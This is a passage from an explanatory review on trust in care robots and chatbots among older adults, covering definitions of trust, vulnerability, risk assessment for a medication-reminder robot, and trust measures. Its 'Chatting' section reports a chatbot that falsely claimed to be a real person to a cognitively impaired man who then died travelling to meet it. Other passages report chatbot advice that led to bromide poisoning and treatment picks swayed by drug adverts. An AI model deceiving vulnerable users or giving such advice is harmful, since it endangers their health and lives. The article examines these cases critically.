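# Trust in robots and virtual agents among older adults and patients: what shapes it and how to keep it in line with performance

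## What it means for a vulnerable person to trust a robot

Researchers on trust in care robots study when people who are old, ill or dependent come to rely on machines that help them, and whether the machines deserve that trust. The field grew out of studies of trust between colleagues and of pilots and plant operators who work with automatic controls. It has become more important in practice as the machines have moved into homes. Some US states now subsidise companion robots through public health programmes (Sweatman, 2026, *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*). The University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) announced in October that it was recruiting older people to use ElliQ, a companion robot that gives reminders and checks on their wellbeing.

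Suppose a man in his late seventies with mild memory loss lives alone and has several tablets to take each day. A small robot in his kitchen announces when each tablet is due, following a schedule his daughter entered. If he asks whether he has already taken one, the robot answers from the record of a sensor that registers each time he opens a pillbox compartment. The answer is usually right, but it will be wrong if he opened the compartment and left the tablet on the counter, or if the doctor changed the prescription and nobody updated the schedule. He is badly placed to catch such a mistake because he would have to check it against the memory he needs the robot to support. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), which interviewed four people aged 70 to 90, reports the same difficulty with remembering when to take medicine and whether one has taken it.

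AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) described Brenda and Brian Marquis, a New Hampshire couple whose robot, Robbie, rolls into the living room several times a day with a prompt. Brian has a brain injury and dementia. Robbie follows a written routine of meals, water, exercise and medicines and has no part in deciding doses, according to a Taiwanese retelling by 林, *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (2026). Brenda can now go out to shop, which she used to avoid, but Brian is then alone with the robot.

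### The machines concerned

Some care robots give physical help. RIBA uses its human-like arms to move patients between bed and wheelchair, Obi feeds people, and researchers have used Stretch RE1 for bathing. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviews 47 papers on trust and older people, and counts both lifting robots and companions as socially assistive. In discussing trust, it is more useful to keep the term for robots that help mainly through social interaction, such as talking, reminding or encouraging. Pearl, which reminds older patients of medicines and appointments, is one. Another is the therapy robot in *Co-STAR* (2026), with which people with dementia in nine homes completed 31 sessions of mental exercises in a week; technical faults got in the way of further sessions more than lack of motivation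 did. The kitchen robot also belongs in this group. The distinction matters for trust because the harm from a wrong reminder depends on what the listener does next, whereas a feeding robot can hurt someone directly with the spoon.

Virtual agents, such as chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters, converse with people but have no robot body. One voice assistant collects symptom reports from older adults and summarizes them for clinicians. A simpler, related technology is the reminder system in *Remindful* (2026), which ran on iPads in the homes of two people with dementia and their family carers, for four weeks in one home and eight in the other.

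Many of these machines now speak using large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, found that developers mostly add the model to an existing robot as a conversational layer and leave the parts that control movement largely unchanged. These robots therefore talk much more freely than earlier ones but have few other new abilities. Swedish older adults who talked with an early version, based on the 2022 model GPT-3.5, encountered interruptions, incoherent replies and outdated information. Later, a geriatric day-care unit saw fewer comprehension failures after it added a language model to its robot. Invented statements remain a problem in realistic use, and few of the studies that Qiu and colleagues reviewed include guidance on when a carer should step in.

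### Trust and the beliefs beneath it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most widely cited definition of trust. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable here means having something important to lose. The man in the kitchen could lose his health, and he cannot inspect the sensor.

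The earlier definition of trust assumed a trustee who appears to act of its own will, which describes a colleague better than a pill reminder. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) adapted the idea to machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

They preferred "attitude" to "willingness" because they borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. The man believes that the robot has been right all week, so he feels that it will help him through the day. That feeling is trust. He then intends to take the tablet when the robot announces it, and at eight o'clock he does, unless he is asleep or cannot open the box. A researcher who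 treats taking the tablet as trust confuses trust with the other things that affect whether he takes it.

The definition of trust matters more for a man with memory loss than for an office worker. Mayer and colleagues (1995) held that a person who trusts has recognised a risk and accepted it. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they called someone who never considers that things might go wrong confident rather than trusting. A man with memory loss may forget that the robot gave him a wrong reminder last week, and with it the idea that the robot can be wrong at all. By this definition he would hardly count as trusting, though he is the person to worry about most. Lee and See's definition still covers him, because in it uncertainty and vulnerability belong to the situation, whether or not he has them in mind.

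How far the robot deserves trust is its trustworthiness. What the man believes on that score is its perceived trustworthiness, and the two can lie far apart. Mayer and colleagues divided the belief into ability, benevolence and integrity:

- Ability is skill within a particular domain. The man may think the robot excellent at keeping time and hopeless on side effects.
- Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the person good, aside from any profit in it.
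- Integrity is adherence to principles the person finds acceptable. He might accept a robot that reports missed doses to his daughter, or he might think it a spy.

Skill, honesty and attachment to the person who trusts vary independently. A mentor can be skilled and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be wise to keep quiet about mistakes.

Benevolence is hard to apply to a machine, which may have no wishes for anyone. Lee and See replaced the three qualities with performance (what the automation does), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended). In these terms, the man's sense that the robot "wants" him to stay well is a belief about the people who made and installed it, and it can be right or wrong.

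Some philosophers call trust in an artefact a category mistake, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) treats the dispute as unresolved. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) discusses Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal. A robot can disappoint people because it malfunctions or because they overestimated it. The distinction is useful even if the philosophical dispute is unresolved, because a user who feels betrayed by a missed reminder has assumed that the robot had goodwill towards them. A carer would want to know that.

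### Vulnerable through the situation or through one's condition

Both definitions of trust depend on vulnerability. Trust researchers mostly use this word differently from nurses, to mean that an interaction exposes a person to loss, whoever that person is. This is called situational vulnerability. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) sorts experiments by it into four kinds: depending on a robot of uncertain competence to complete a task, giving it personal information without knowing how it will be used, playing economic games with money at risk, and standing close to a large, heavy robot. A healthy thirty-year-old who plays an investment game against a robot is vulnerable in this sense.

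Care practice starts from personal vulnerability, meaning that impaired memory, illness, dependence or isolation exposes someone to loss in much of what they do, with or without a robot. Gul and colleagues use "vulnerable populations" in this sense, and *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), based on interviews with residents, relatives, carers and therapists, refers to a vulnerability inherent in elderly care.

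The man has both kinds of vulnerability, and one makes the other worse. A mistaken reminder puts anyone at risk of a double dose. Most people would ignore it because they would remember taking the first tablet, but he may have forgotten and take another.

The label "high-vulnerability" can mislead a care manager searching for studies of patients. In *Factors affecting trust in high-vulnerability human-robot interaction contexts* (2020), it describes the encounter, not the participants, who were people online watching a video of a guard robot.

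Studies of patients are scarcer than the papers' titles suggest. Many of the 47 papers that Gul and colleagues reviewed tested healthy older adults without age-related disabilities, and only five put people together with a robot in a home. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer work, where adults without disabilities tried out a feeding robot and healthy employees tried out a wellbeing coach. Even *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), which tested a prototype for a problem very similar to the man's, used a broad adult sample with few older people who manage several medicines. Much of the evidence on trust in robots thus comes from people who had something to lose in the experiment but were neither ill nor dependent. Studies with people like the man are needed to find out whether it carries over to the kitchen.

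### Following a robot without trusting it

A person relies on a system by following its advice or leaving a task to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something to judge case by case.

A person can rely completely on a robot he trusts little. For example, one Sunday a man cannot recall whether he has taken his evening tablet. He doubts his robot because he happens to remember that it was wrong on Thursday, but his daughter is not answering the phone and the pharmacy is shut. The robot says he has not taken the tablet, so he takes it.

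Mayer and colleagues anticipated that a lack of alternatives can lead people in offices to cooperate with someone they do not trust. Lee and See add that self-confidence affects reliance. In the experiments they reviewed, operators who doubted their own manual control were more inclined to leave the work to the automatic controller. These were machine operators rather than patients, but memory loss plausibly reduces the same confidence. Other motives for relying on a system have little to do with the competence of the person or the system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among them.

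People sometimes rely on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but often turned to the AI anyway, because it was available at all hours and wouldn't judge them for asking. Students are not frail, but the same motive could plausibly lead a man who has already rung his daughter twice that day about the same tablet to ask a robot instead. Experiments can also lead people to obey a robot for reasons other than trust. Gul and colleagues cite one in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part, and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers.

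A person can also trust a robot without relying on it. The man may trust the robot fully but sleep through the reminder, much as an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

People who work in care tend to assume a tighter link between trusting a robot and following it. "Trust from the residents is necessary for them to follow the robot," a carer said in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* This judgement from practice probably holds where a sceptical resident can ask a nurse instead, but it fails on the Sunday evening, when there is no nurse to ask. Researchers therefore need to ask about trust and compliance separately. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) did so with a video of a family healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory of taking medication. Viewers chose whether to go by the robot, the memory or neither,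 and then rated their trust in the robot on a separate questionnaire. For the daughter, this means that a log full of obeyed reminders is poor evidence that her father trusts the robot, and even poorer evidence that he should.

### Trust that rises and falls with performance

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and also the process of bringing the two into line. Lee and See drew it as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along the diagonal. Over-trust, where trust is higher than the system's performance warrants, is above the line, and under-trust, which they call distrust, is below it.

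Earlier automation provides examples of both over-trust and under-trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. In the kitchen, the man can end up taking a second dose if he over-trusts a reminder given because the sensor missed the first, or skipping doses he needs if he under-trusts the reminders and dismisses correct ones.

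No single level of trust can be right for the whole robot, though. It keeps time almost perfectly but is less dependable at detecting whether the man put a tablet from the box in his mouth. If it speaks through a language model, it may also give a fluent but false answer to a question about mixing medicines. Lee and See call it functional specificity when a person's trust follows each function separately, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from one moment to the next, such as a change on the morning after a new prescription. They use a third term, resolution, for how finely trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Resolution is poor if the sensor deteriorates badly and the man's trust barely changes.

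Their advice to designers is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". This is hard to follow because trust responds to things that have no bearing on performance. In one study they cite, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. Explanations have a mixed record as a remedy. Research reviewed in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that they increase reliance without helping people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A warmer voice would not make the kitchen robot's sensor more reliable. It might help the man if he had been ignoring good reminders, but if he already believed every answer, it would make another double dose more likely. A good design lets his trust drop when the sensor begins to fail.

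Experimenters often judge results by how much trust rises rather than by how well it matches the robot's performance. McKenna and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated trust can put users in danger or lead them to reject robots, yet they describe a rise in trust as an improvement when they pool results. Unless someone has also measured how well each robot performed, we can't tell whether a rise brings people nearer to calibration or takes them further from it.

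## Establishing what the person stands to lose

Before anyone can judge whether the man trusts his robot too much, they need to know what he could lose from its mistakes, which depends on what the robot is doing. Hannibal (2023), in *The Trust Vulnerability Relation*, argues that trust arises in particular encounters between a person and a robot, and that researchers should study it there. The man's daughter or a care manager can apply the same idea by listing the robot's tasks and asking, for each one, what he could lose if the robot got it wrong, how likely he is to notice, whether anyone could undo the harm, and who else would catch the error.

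The kitchen robot reminds him about tablets, answers his questions about health and chats with him. A first attempt at its assessment might look like this:

| Task | What he could lose | Would he notice an error? | Can anyone undo it? | Who else might catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Health, through a missed or doubled dose | Unlikely, since he would have to remember the first tablet | A missed dose often, a swallowed one rarely | His daughter, if she counts the tablets |
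| Answering health questions | Health, through an unsuitable medicine or a delayed visit to the doctor | Rarely, if the answer merely leaves something out | It depends how soon someone finds out | A pharmacist or doctor, if he asks before acting |
| Chatting | Money, private information, contact with other people | Seldom, because it feels like good company | Money sometimes, disclosed information hardly ever | A relative who knows about the conversations |

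A serious loss is less worrying if the father himself or a pharmacist would catch the error first. The daughter should worry most about tasks where the harm would last and only her father could prevent it.

### Reminding

How much he could lose depends on the medicine. A second vitamin pill is usually harmless, but a second dose of insulin or a blood thinner can put him in hospital. The daughter can ask the pharmacist which of his medicines are dangerous to double or miss, and give each of those its own row.

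General figures give only a rough idea of how much is at stake. Sharma, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drug‐related problems among older adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment and dementia*, report that drug-related problems cause up to 30% of hospital admissions in this group. But these problems include unsuitable prescriptions and drug interactions, which a reminder cannot affect. *Adverse drug reactions in older adults* cites a narrower figure from a study of 30,000 people aged 65 and over. The researchers attributed 23.5% of adverse drug events to patients' own errors, often in taking the medicine or in changing the treatment themselves. Reminders could prevent some of these errors, but could also cause more if they are wrong.

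He is unlikely to notice a wrong reminder. Forgetful patients tend to give unreliable accounts of when and how often they take their medicines, according to *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy*. Cognitive impairment also leads people to under-report side effects, so he may not mention the extra tablet or the dizziness that follows it.

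Someone else therefore has to catch the error. Medication researchers call an error caught before it does harm a near miss. *Implementation of the Medication Literacy Assessment Instrument MELIA*, a study of home care, cites findings that problems affect 19.8% to 48.4% of prescribed drugs in that setting, and that up to 26% of these problems are harmful errors. It describes patients and their families as important to medication safety, but many older people have no regular help with their medicines. For *Patterns of Medication Management and Associated Medical and Clinical Features*, Dixe, Pinho and colleagues (2023) interviewed 112 people aged 65 or over at one Portuguese health centre. Of these, 94 managed their own medicines, 14 had help from relatives and four had help from professionals. People with cognitive impairment had help more often, but people who lived alone were no more likely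 to have it than those who lived with others.

A second person can catch the robot's mistakes only if her information doesn't come from the robot. If a daughter checks on her father by reading the robot's log, she sees the same sensor record that misled him. She has to count the tablets left in the box instead.

### Answering health questions

Health advice can be bad even when every statement in it is true. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (2026) includes a hypothetical case of a 79-year-old who asks for a painkiller. Ibuprofen seems like a reasonable suggestion, but the patient has kidney disease. He would notice the error only if he knew that the system should have asked about his kidneys.

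People without medical training are poor judges of AI-generated medical answers. For the MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, researchers showed 300 participants medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants could not effectively tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors', and they showed a strong tendency to follow them, according to an earlier version of the paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024).

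The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones no longer make some of the cruder mistakes. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth retells the case of a 60-year-old who read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake, but he found that their omissions were still a problem. Houston (2026), however, reports in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers in a test of five widely used chatbots were "highly problematic".

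Advertising can change a chatbot's treatment recommendation, and nobody can tell from a single recommendation whether it has. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases. When the researchers added a clearly labelled drug advert, the share of responses that chose the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%.

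The bromide case also shows why the last two columns of the table belong together. The man spent three weeks in hospital because he had followed his diet for three months without anyone questioning it. A pharmacist could have stopped him on the first day, but he had no reason to ask one. The man in the kitchen has a pharmacist, and the potential loss in this row is much smaller if he rings her before taking anything new.

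### Chatting

Conversation is usually the least risky of the three tasks, but its worst outcomes can be grave. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had had a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He exchanged messages on Facebook Messenger with a chatbot called Big sis Billie. He asked it several times whether it was real, and it replied that it was and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train there, and died three days later.

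Wongbandue had little chance of noticing the error. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. His wife suspected a robbery, his daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his son called the police, but none of them knew about the chatbot until they opened Messenger the day after his fall. Big sis Billie was a social-media character rather than a care robot, and one case cannot show how often this happens. For the assessment, the case shows that worried relatives may be unable to catch an error if they don't know whom, or what, the person has been talking to.

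Slower losses are probably more common. In *Situating Vulnerability*, a philosophical paper on chatbots that behave like caring companions, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that attachment builds up over many conversations while the user feels that things are going well. A companion that is always available and never takes offence can become easier to deal with than people, and friendships may lapse. If so, the daughter will learn little by asking the man whether the robot has caused any problems. She would learn more by asking whom else he has spoken to that week.

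Xu and colleagues also point out that companion systems have given isolated people real support. A careful assessment therefore records what the man would lose if she took the robot away, including its reminders.

### Four kinds of exposure

People who fill in such a table tend to write down the losses they already fear. Four categories from McKenna and colleagues can prompt them to think of others: a robot of uncertain competence, requests for personal information, money at risk, and a large robot close by. McKenna and colleagues linked these categories to five types of risk from earlier research: performance risk (taking part in a task turns out badly), privacy risk (to personal information), financial risk (loss of money), physical risk (danger to the body), and security risk (interference by criminals).

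For the kitchen robot, performance risk covers wrong reminders and bad answers. The other types of risk raise questions the daughter might have missed, such as who can read the record of his conversations, whether the robot recommends products, and whether a stranger who got into its account could learn when he is alone. Physical risk is slight for a small robot on a kitchen counter but would be the main concern for one that lifts him out of bed.

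The list does not rank these losses by severity. Performance risk, as McKenna and colleagues define it, covers both losing a card game and taking a double dose of heart medicine, so the assessor still has to judge how severe each loss would be.

### Does the kind of exposure change how trust responds?

McKenna and colleagues also used the categories to ask whether trust is easier to gain in some situations than in others. They screened 5,309 records from January 2011 to June 2020 and kept 21 studies, which provided 36 effect sizes. They expressed each effect size as Hedges' g, which is the difference in average trust between two versions of a robot or its setting, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means that average trust was half a standard deviation higher with one version than with the other.

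McKenna and colleagues found a pooled effect of g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.59), which fell to 0.33 after they removed four extreme results. On average, the changes that experimenters made raised trust moderately, but the results varied a good deal. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.74 to 1.45 with all the results and from −0.12 to 0.78 without the extreme ones. So even in the second case, a new change might have no effect on trust or slightly lower it.

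They then estimated the effect separately for each category:

| Kind of exposure | Studies | Effect on trust (g) | Standard error | Examples of what experimenters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain competence | 7 | 0.49 | 0.13 | Where the robot looked; whether a tablet or a robot gave fitness instruction |
| Requests for personal information | 4 | 0.26 | 0.20 | How expressive the robot was; whether a counselling agent showed empathy |
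| Money at risk | 5 | 0.26 | 0.14 | The robot's reputation; how fairly it shared out money |
| Large robot close by | 3 | 0.13 | 0.29 | How the robot moved; whether it carried food |

McKenna and colleagues concluded from these figures that people who want to build trust should work on the robot's performance in situations where users are unsure of its reliability. The effect in the first row is the largest, but their two statistical tests give different results on whether it is reliably larger than the others.

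The first test examined whether the true average effect could be the same in all four categories (μ₁ = μ₂ = μ₃ = μ₄). It used a model with an intercept, which estimates how much each of the other three categories differs from a reference category, and tested whether all three differences could be zero. The result was QM(3) = 2.19, p = 0.53. If the true averages were equal, differences at least as large as those in the table would occur more than half the time.

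The second test used the same model without the intercept, so that each coefficient is the average effect for one category. It tested whether μ₁ = μ₂ = μ₃ = μ₄ = 0. The result was significant (QM(4) = 18.60, p < 0.001), so at least one of the four effects differs from zero, which the pooled figure had already made likely. The test could still be strongly significant if every category had the same true effect of 0.33, in which case the kind of exposure would make no difference.

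*Meta-Regression Models With or Without an Intercept*, part of the documentation for the metafor software they used, demonstrates this with 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine. Each trial used one of three methods to assign people to groups. With an intercept, the test for differences between the methods gives p = 0.41. Removing the intercept changes this to p = 0.001, with the same data and essentially the same model, but the new result reflects the effect of the vaccine and doesn't show whether the method of assignment matters. Dewey (2021), in *Removing the intercept in rma.mv after non-significant QM/F test*, made the same point to a researcher who had removed the intercept after a non-significant result.

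In McKenna and colleagues' table, only the estimate for uncertain competence passes the usual significance threshold, so the table does not support their statement that each category has a significant effect of its own. This does not mean that the other three effects are smaller. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.32 if the two are treated as independent, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.3 to 1.0. The categories may differ, but 21 studies are too few to detect the differences.

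Another weakness of the advice to improve performance is that few of the experiments on uncertain competence changed how well the robot did its job. Most varied its voice, its gaze, its body or what it said. The clearest exception, which compared an algorithm that learned with one that did not, produced the largest effect in the collection (3.03), but McKenna and colleagues removed it as one of four extreme results. The estimate of 0.49 therefore mostly reflects changes in manner, and an average over such different changes is hard to interpret.

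Excluding results changed the estimate for large robots even more. Two of the four excluded results came from a study of a home-assistance robot and were the most negative in the collection, at −0.59 and −0.99. A simple average of all five results for large robots is about −0.27, whereas the three that remained gave the estimate of 0.13. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about removing extreme results. For someone choosing a lifting robot, that decision determines whether the evidence is slightly favorable or slightly unfavorable.

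The categories are uncertain too. Two of the paper's authors assigned the studies to them and settled disagreements by discussion. They found this difficult because nearly every study involved some doubt about the robot's performance, and they say independent raters would have been better. The text lists one experiment, in which a robot asked people to let it into a dormitory, under requests for personal information, but the table lists it under large robots. The paper defines vulnerability as something the user feels, but its categories are based on descriptions of the experiments, so we don't know how vulnerable the participants felt.

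The categories are a useful list of things to look for. But the daughter can't infer from the effect sizes that the robot's reminders will affect her father's trust more than its questions about his private life will.

### What makes one user more exposed than another

The possible loss depends largely on the robot's task, and much of the rest of the table depends on the user's condition and circumstances. How readily people trust machines is a separate question from how much they can lose by trusting them.

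Impaired memory or judgement mainly affects whether a person notices an error. In a Portuguese study of 207 people over 65, summarised in *Tools to measure barriers to medication management capacity in older adults*, the chance of managing medicines without any mistake rose steeply with cognitive ability. An assessor can't rely on a diagnosis to reveal the problem, because mild cognitive impairment often goes undetected. The person's own account isn't reliable either, as *Medicines management issues in dementia and coping strategies* lists a lack of insight among the difficulties that people with dementia and their families report. Practical trouble with medicines may be a better clue. In *Barriers to Medication Adherence and Mild Cognitive Impairment Among African Americans*, a study of 1,279 patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure in rural Alabama and North Carolina, those who reported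 three or more obstacles to taking their medicines had 3.8 times the odds of mild cognitive impairment of those who reported none. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 8.3, so reported obstacles are a reason to test someone's memory but can't replace the test.

Acute illness can suddenly change the whole table. A chat about feeling unwell is harmless on most days, but during a heart attack it delays the ambulance. Xu and colleagues warn that a system that soothes people well may cause this delay. They also warn against treating every conversation with a chronically ill person as an emergency. The daughter should fill in the table for a day of acute illness as well as an ordinary day.

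Physical dependence matters even when a person's mind is clear. Someone who cannot push away a feeding robot's spoon may see an error coming and still be unable to avoid it. The assessor also needs to ask whether such a user could act on their doubts.

Isolation removes the people who might catch an error. A lack of alternatives is a slightly different problem, and it can affect even a man with a large family. If his daughter doesn't answer on a Sunday evening and the pharmacy is shut, the robot is his only source of information. Xu and colleagues count anyone in that position as exposed, whatever their age or health.

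Age is a poor substitute for asking about these conditions. Participants in the study by Dixe and colleagues were 77 on average. About a fifth had moderate cognitive impairment, and more than half counted as frail, mostly because of their social circumstances. Those who needed help with their medicines were older than those who did not, but when the researchers analysed the predictors together, only cognitive impairment remained significant. With 112 participants, they could have missed a modest effect of age. Even so, restricting everyone over 75 would have included many people who were managing well and left out a confused man of 60.

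Bioethicists have made a more general case against such rules. Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers rather than as a label on a group. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains that these layers can overlap and that people can acquire or lose them one at a time. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* adds the idea of a trigger, a condition that turns a layer into actual harm. The man's memory loss is one layer, and his daughter's two weeks abroad could be the trigger. Some philosophers prefer to say that all human beings are vulnerable. That may be true, but it does not help anyone find the people who need particular care, as *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* objects.

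Age still has some use as a prompt. Xu and colleagues would let membership of a group prompt closer attention at the start, provided that the person's actual situation then determines what to do. Her father's age is therefore a good reason for the daughter to make the table, but she should not use it to fill in any of the cells.

The same person can be vulnerable in one row and an expert in another. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) observed people looking for health information with ordinary chatbots. Four of the five participants over 65 used notes from their own medical appointments to decide what to tell the system. Someone who does this may well supply the fact about kidney disease that a chatbot did not ask for. Two participants, both men of 68, rated their confidence in finding health information at seven and one out of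 ten.

The man in the kitchen may have lived with angina for twenty years and know exactly how an attack feels. He can correct the robot on that subject, and an assessor who treats him as helpless loses the best available check on what it says. Yet an hour later he may not know whether he has taken his tablet. Expertise can also mislead. The man who ate bromide had studied nutrition at college, which encouraged him to experiment on himself.

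Help can make a person vulnerable in new ways, which Xu and colleagues, following earlier philosophers, call pathogenic vulnerability. Before the robot came, the daughter rang every evening to ask about the tablets. If she stops because the robot now reminds him, nobody will catch its errors, and the table she made before it arrived will be out of date.

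## Measuring trust against the robot's performance

To find out whether her father trusts the robot too much or too little, the daughter needs to measure both how well it performs for him and how much he trusts it or relies on it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research measures only trust, by asking people how much they trust a system in general.

### How often the robot is right for this user

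A manufacturer's test cannot serve as the first measurement, because a sensor that works well in a laboratory may work badly for a man who leaves the lids ajar. General test scores of AI models have the same weakness. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for the user's trust and one for the chatbot's trustworthiness. They started the trustworthiness score at 0.925, the language model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 15 participants' trust started at 0.658 on average, so the system classed all of them as under-trusting before they had asked it anything. Ding and colleagues concluded that the starting trustworthiness score should be based on the kind of task at hand, or that the system should not classify users' trust until it has enough evidence.

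To check the reminders, the daughter can compare the robot's log with the tablets. A weekly count would show her that a tablet is missing but not which reminder went wrong, so a box with a separate compartment for each dose is better. She also needs the pharmacist's current list, in case the schedule is out of date.

A short check tells us little about a robot's reliability, since one that gets 1 in 20 reminders wrong on average still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 checks without a mistake (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Its answers to health questions need a separate test, perhaps with a pharmacist marking its replies to questions the user has actually asked. Averaging the two results would hide poor health advice if the reminders were accurate.

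### Asking the person

The second measurement is harder because trust is an attitude and can't be counted. The simplest method is to ask the person. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, think a single question may be enough if it specifies what the person is trusting the robot to do. The daughter could ask her father whether he trusts the robot to detect whether he has taken his tablet, which is much clearer than asking whether he trusts the robot in general.

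They designed their questionnaire for cases where nobody can specify the task in advance. In its second version, people rate how well 20 words or short phrases describe the robot. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) used this version and lists all 20. Eight concern performance, such as "dependable" and "skilled", and roughly match what Mayer and colleagues called ability. The other twelve, which include "candid", "kind" and "has integrity", are closer to benevolence and integrity. Strictly speaking, the questionnaire therefore measures perceived trustworthiness, not trust itself.

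People can answer "Does Not Fit" when a word seems absurd for the robot, as "principled" might for a pill reminder, so they don't have to invent a rating. They choose this answer more often for simple robots.

Malle and Ullman got five groups of words by asking 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms. But when people rate an actual robot or person, the five scores tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analysis usually finds only two groups, performance and moral qualities. A gap between a robot's "ethical" and "benevolent" scores may therefore mean very little.

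The questionnaire's validation is also limited. The chapter that introduced the first version reported no test of validity, according to the expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). Ullman later showed that each of the five scores responds to relevant information. For example, learning that a robot is kind changes the benevolence score most. But *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that participants in the validation work read sentences about a robot's behaviour, and that the measure may be less reliable when people interact with a real robot.

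The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that researchers developed it for the US defence community, which until then could learn about operators' trust only by watching how they relied on a system. Some items measure whether people think they understand the system, and the rest measure whether they think it performs well. Separating the two is useful for the man in the kitchen, who may think highly of the robot without knowing that it can detect whether the lid is open but not whether he has swallowed the tablet. He may also be wrong to think he understands the robot, and TOAST can't show this because it measures only what he believes.

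Some researchers ask people how accurate or reliable a machine is and treat the answer as a measure of trust. The guide *Measurement of Trust in Automation* advises against using these questions alone. These questions measure what a person believes about the machine's ability, but not whether the person feels able to depend on it when something is at stake.

### What researchers have asked older people

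Gul and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on older adults and robots and found no agreed method for measuring trust. Of these, 24 used validated questionnaires and 18 used questions written for the particular study. In 14 papers, a questionnaire about acceptance served as a stand-in for trust. The most common were UTAUT, which measures people's readiness to adopt a technology, and the Almere questionnaire, a version of UTAUT for older people and assistive robots. One form of Almere has 39 items, but Gul and colleagues quote only one about trust: "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice".

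Measuring acceptance is a poor substitute for measuring trust. The man may welcome the robot because it is easy to use and plays his favourite songs but still doubt its reminders, or he may believe what it says but not want it in his kitchen. Even some of the instruments that Gul and colleagues class as direct measures of trust are doubtful. One is a scale of negative attitudes towards robots, which two of the studies used to assess anxiety.

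The timing of the questionnaires also limits the results. In 14 of the studies that used validated questionnaires, participants completed them only after meeting the robot, and in five, only before. In another five, participants completed them both before and after, which is the minimum needed to see whether the encounter changed their answers.

Almost half of the studies took place in laboratories, the most common setting, and 11% in homes. Only 23 studies used a physical robot, while 13 showed pictures, videos or simulations and 11 used no robot. Most of the older participants were healthy. The better-known trust questionnaires have hardly been tested with people like the man in the kitchen. Only one of the 47 papers used TOAST, with 15 participants whose average age was 30, and none used Malle and Ullman's questionnaire. A care manager who uses either will get a score but have no scores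 from similar patients to compare it with.

### When memory or concentration is poor

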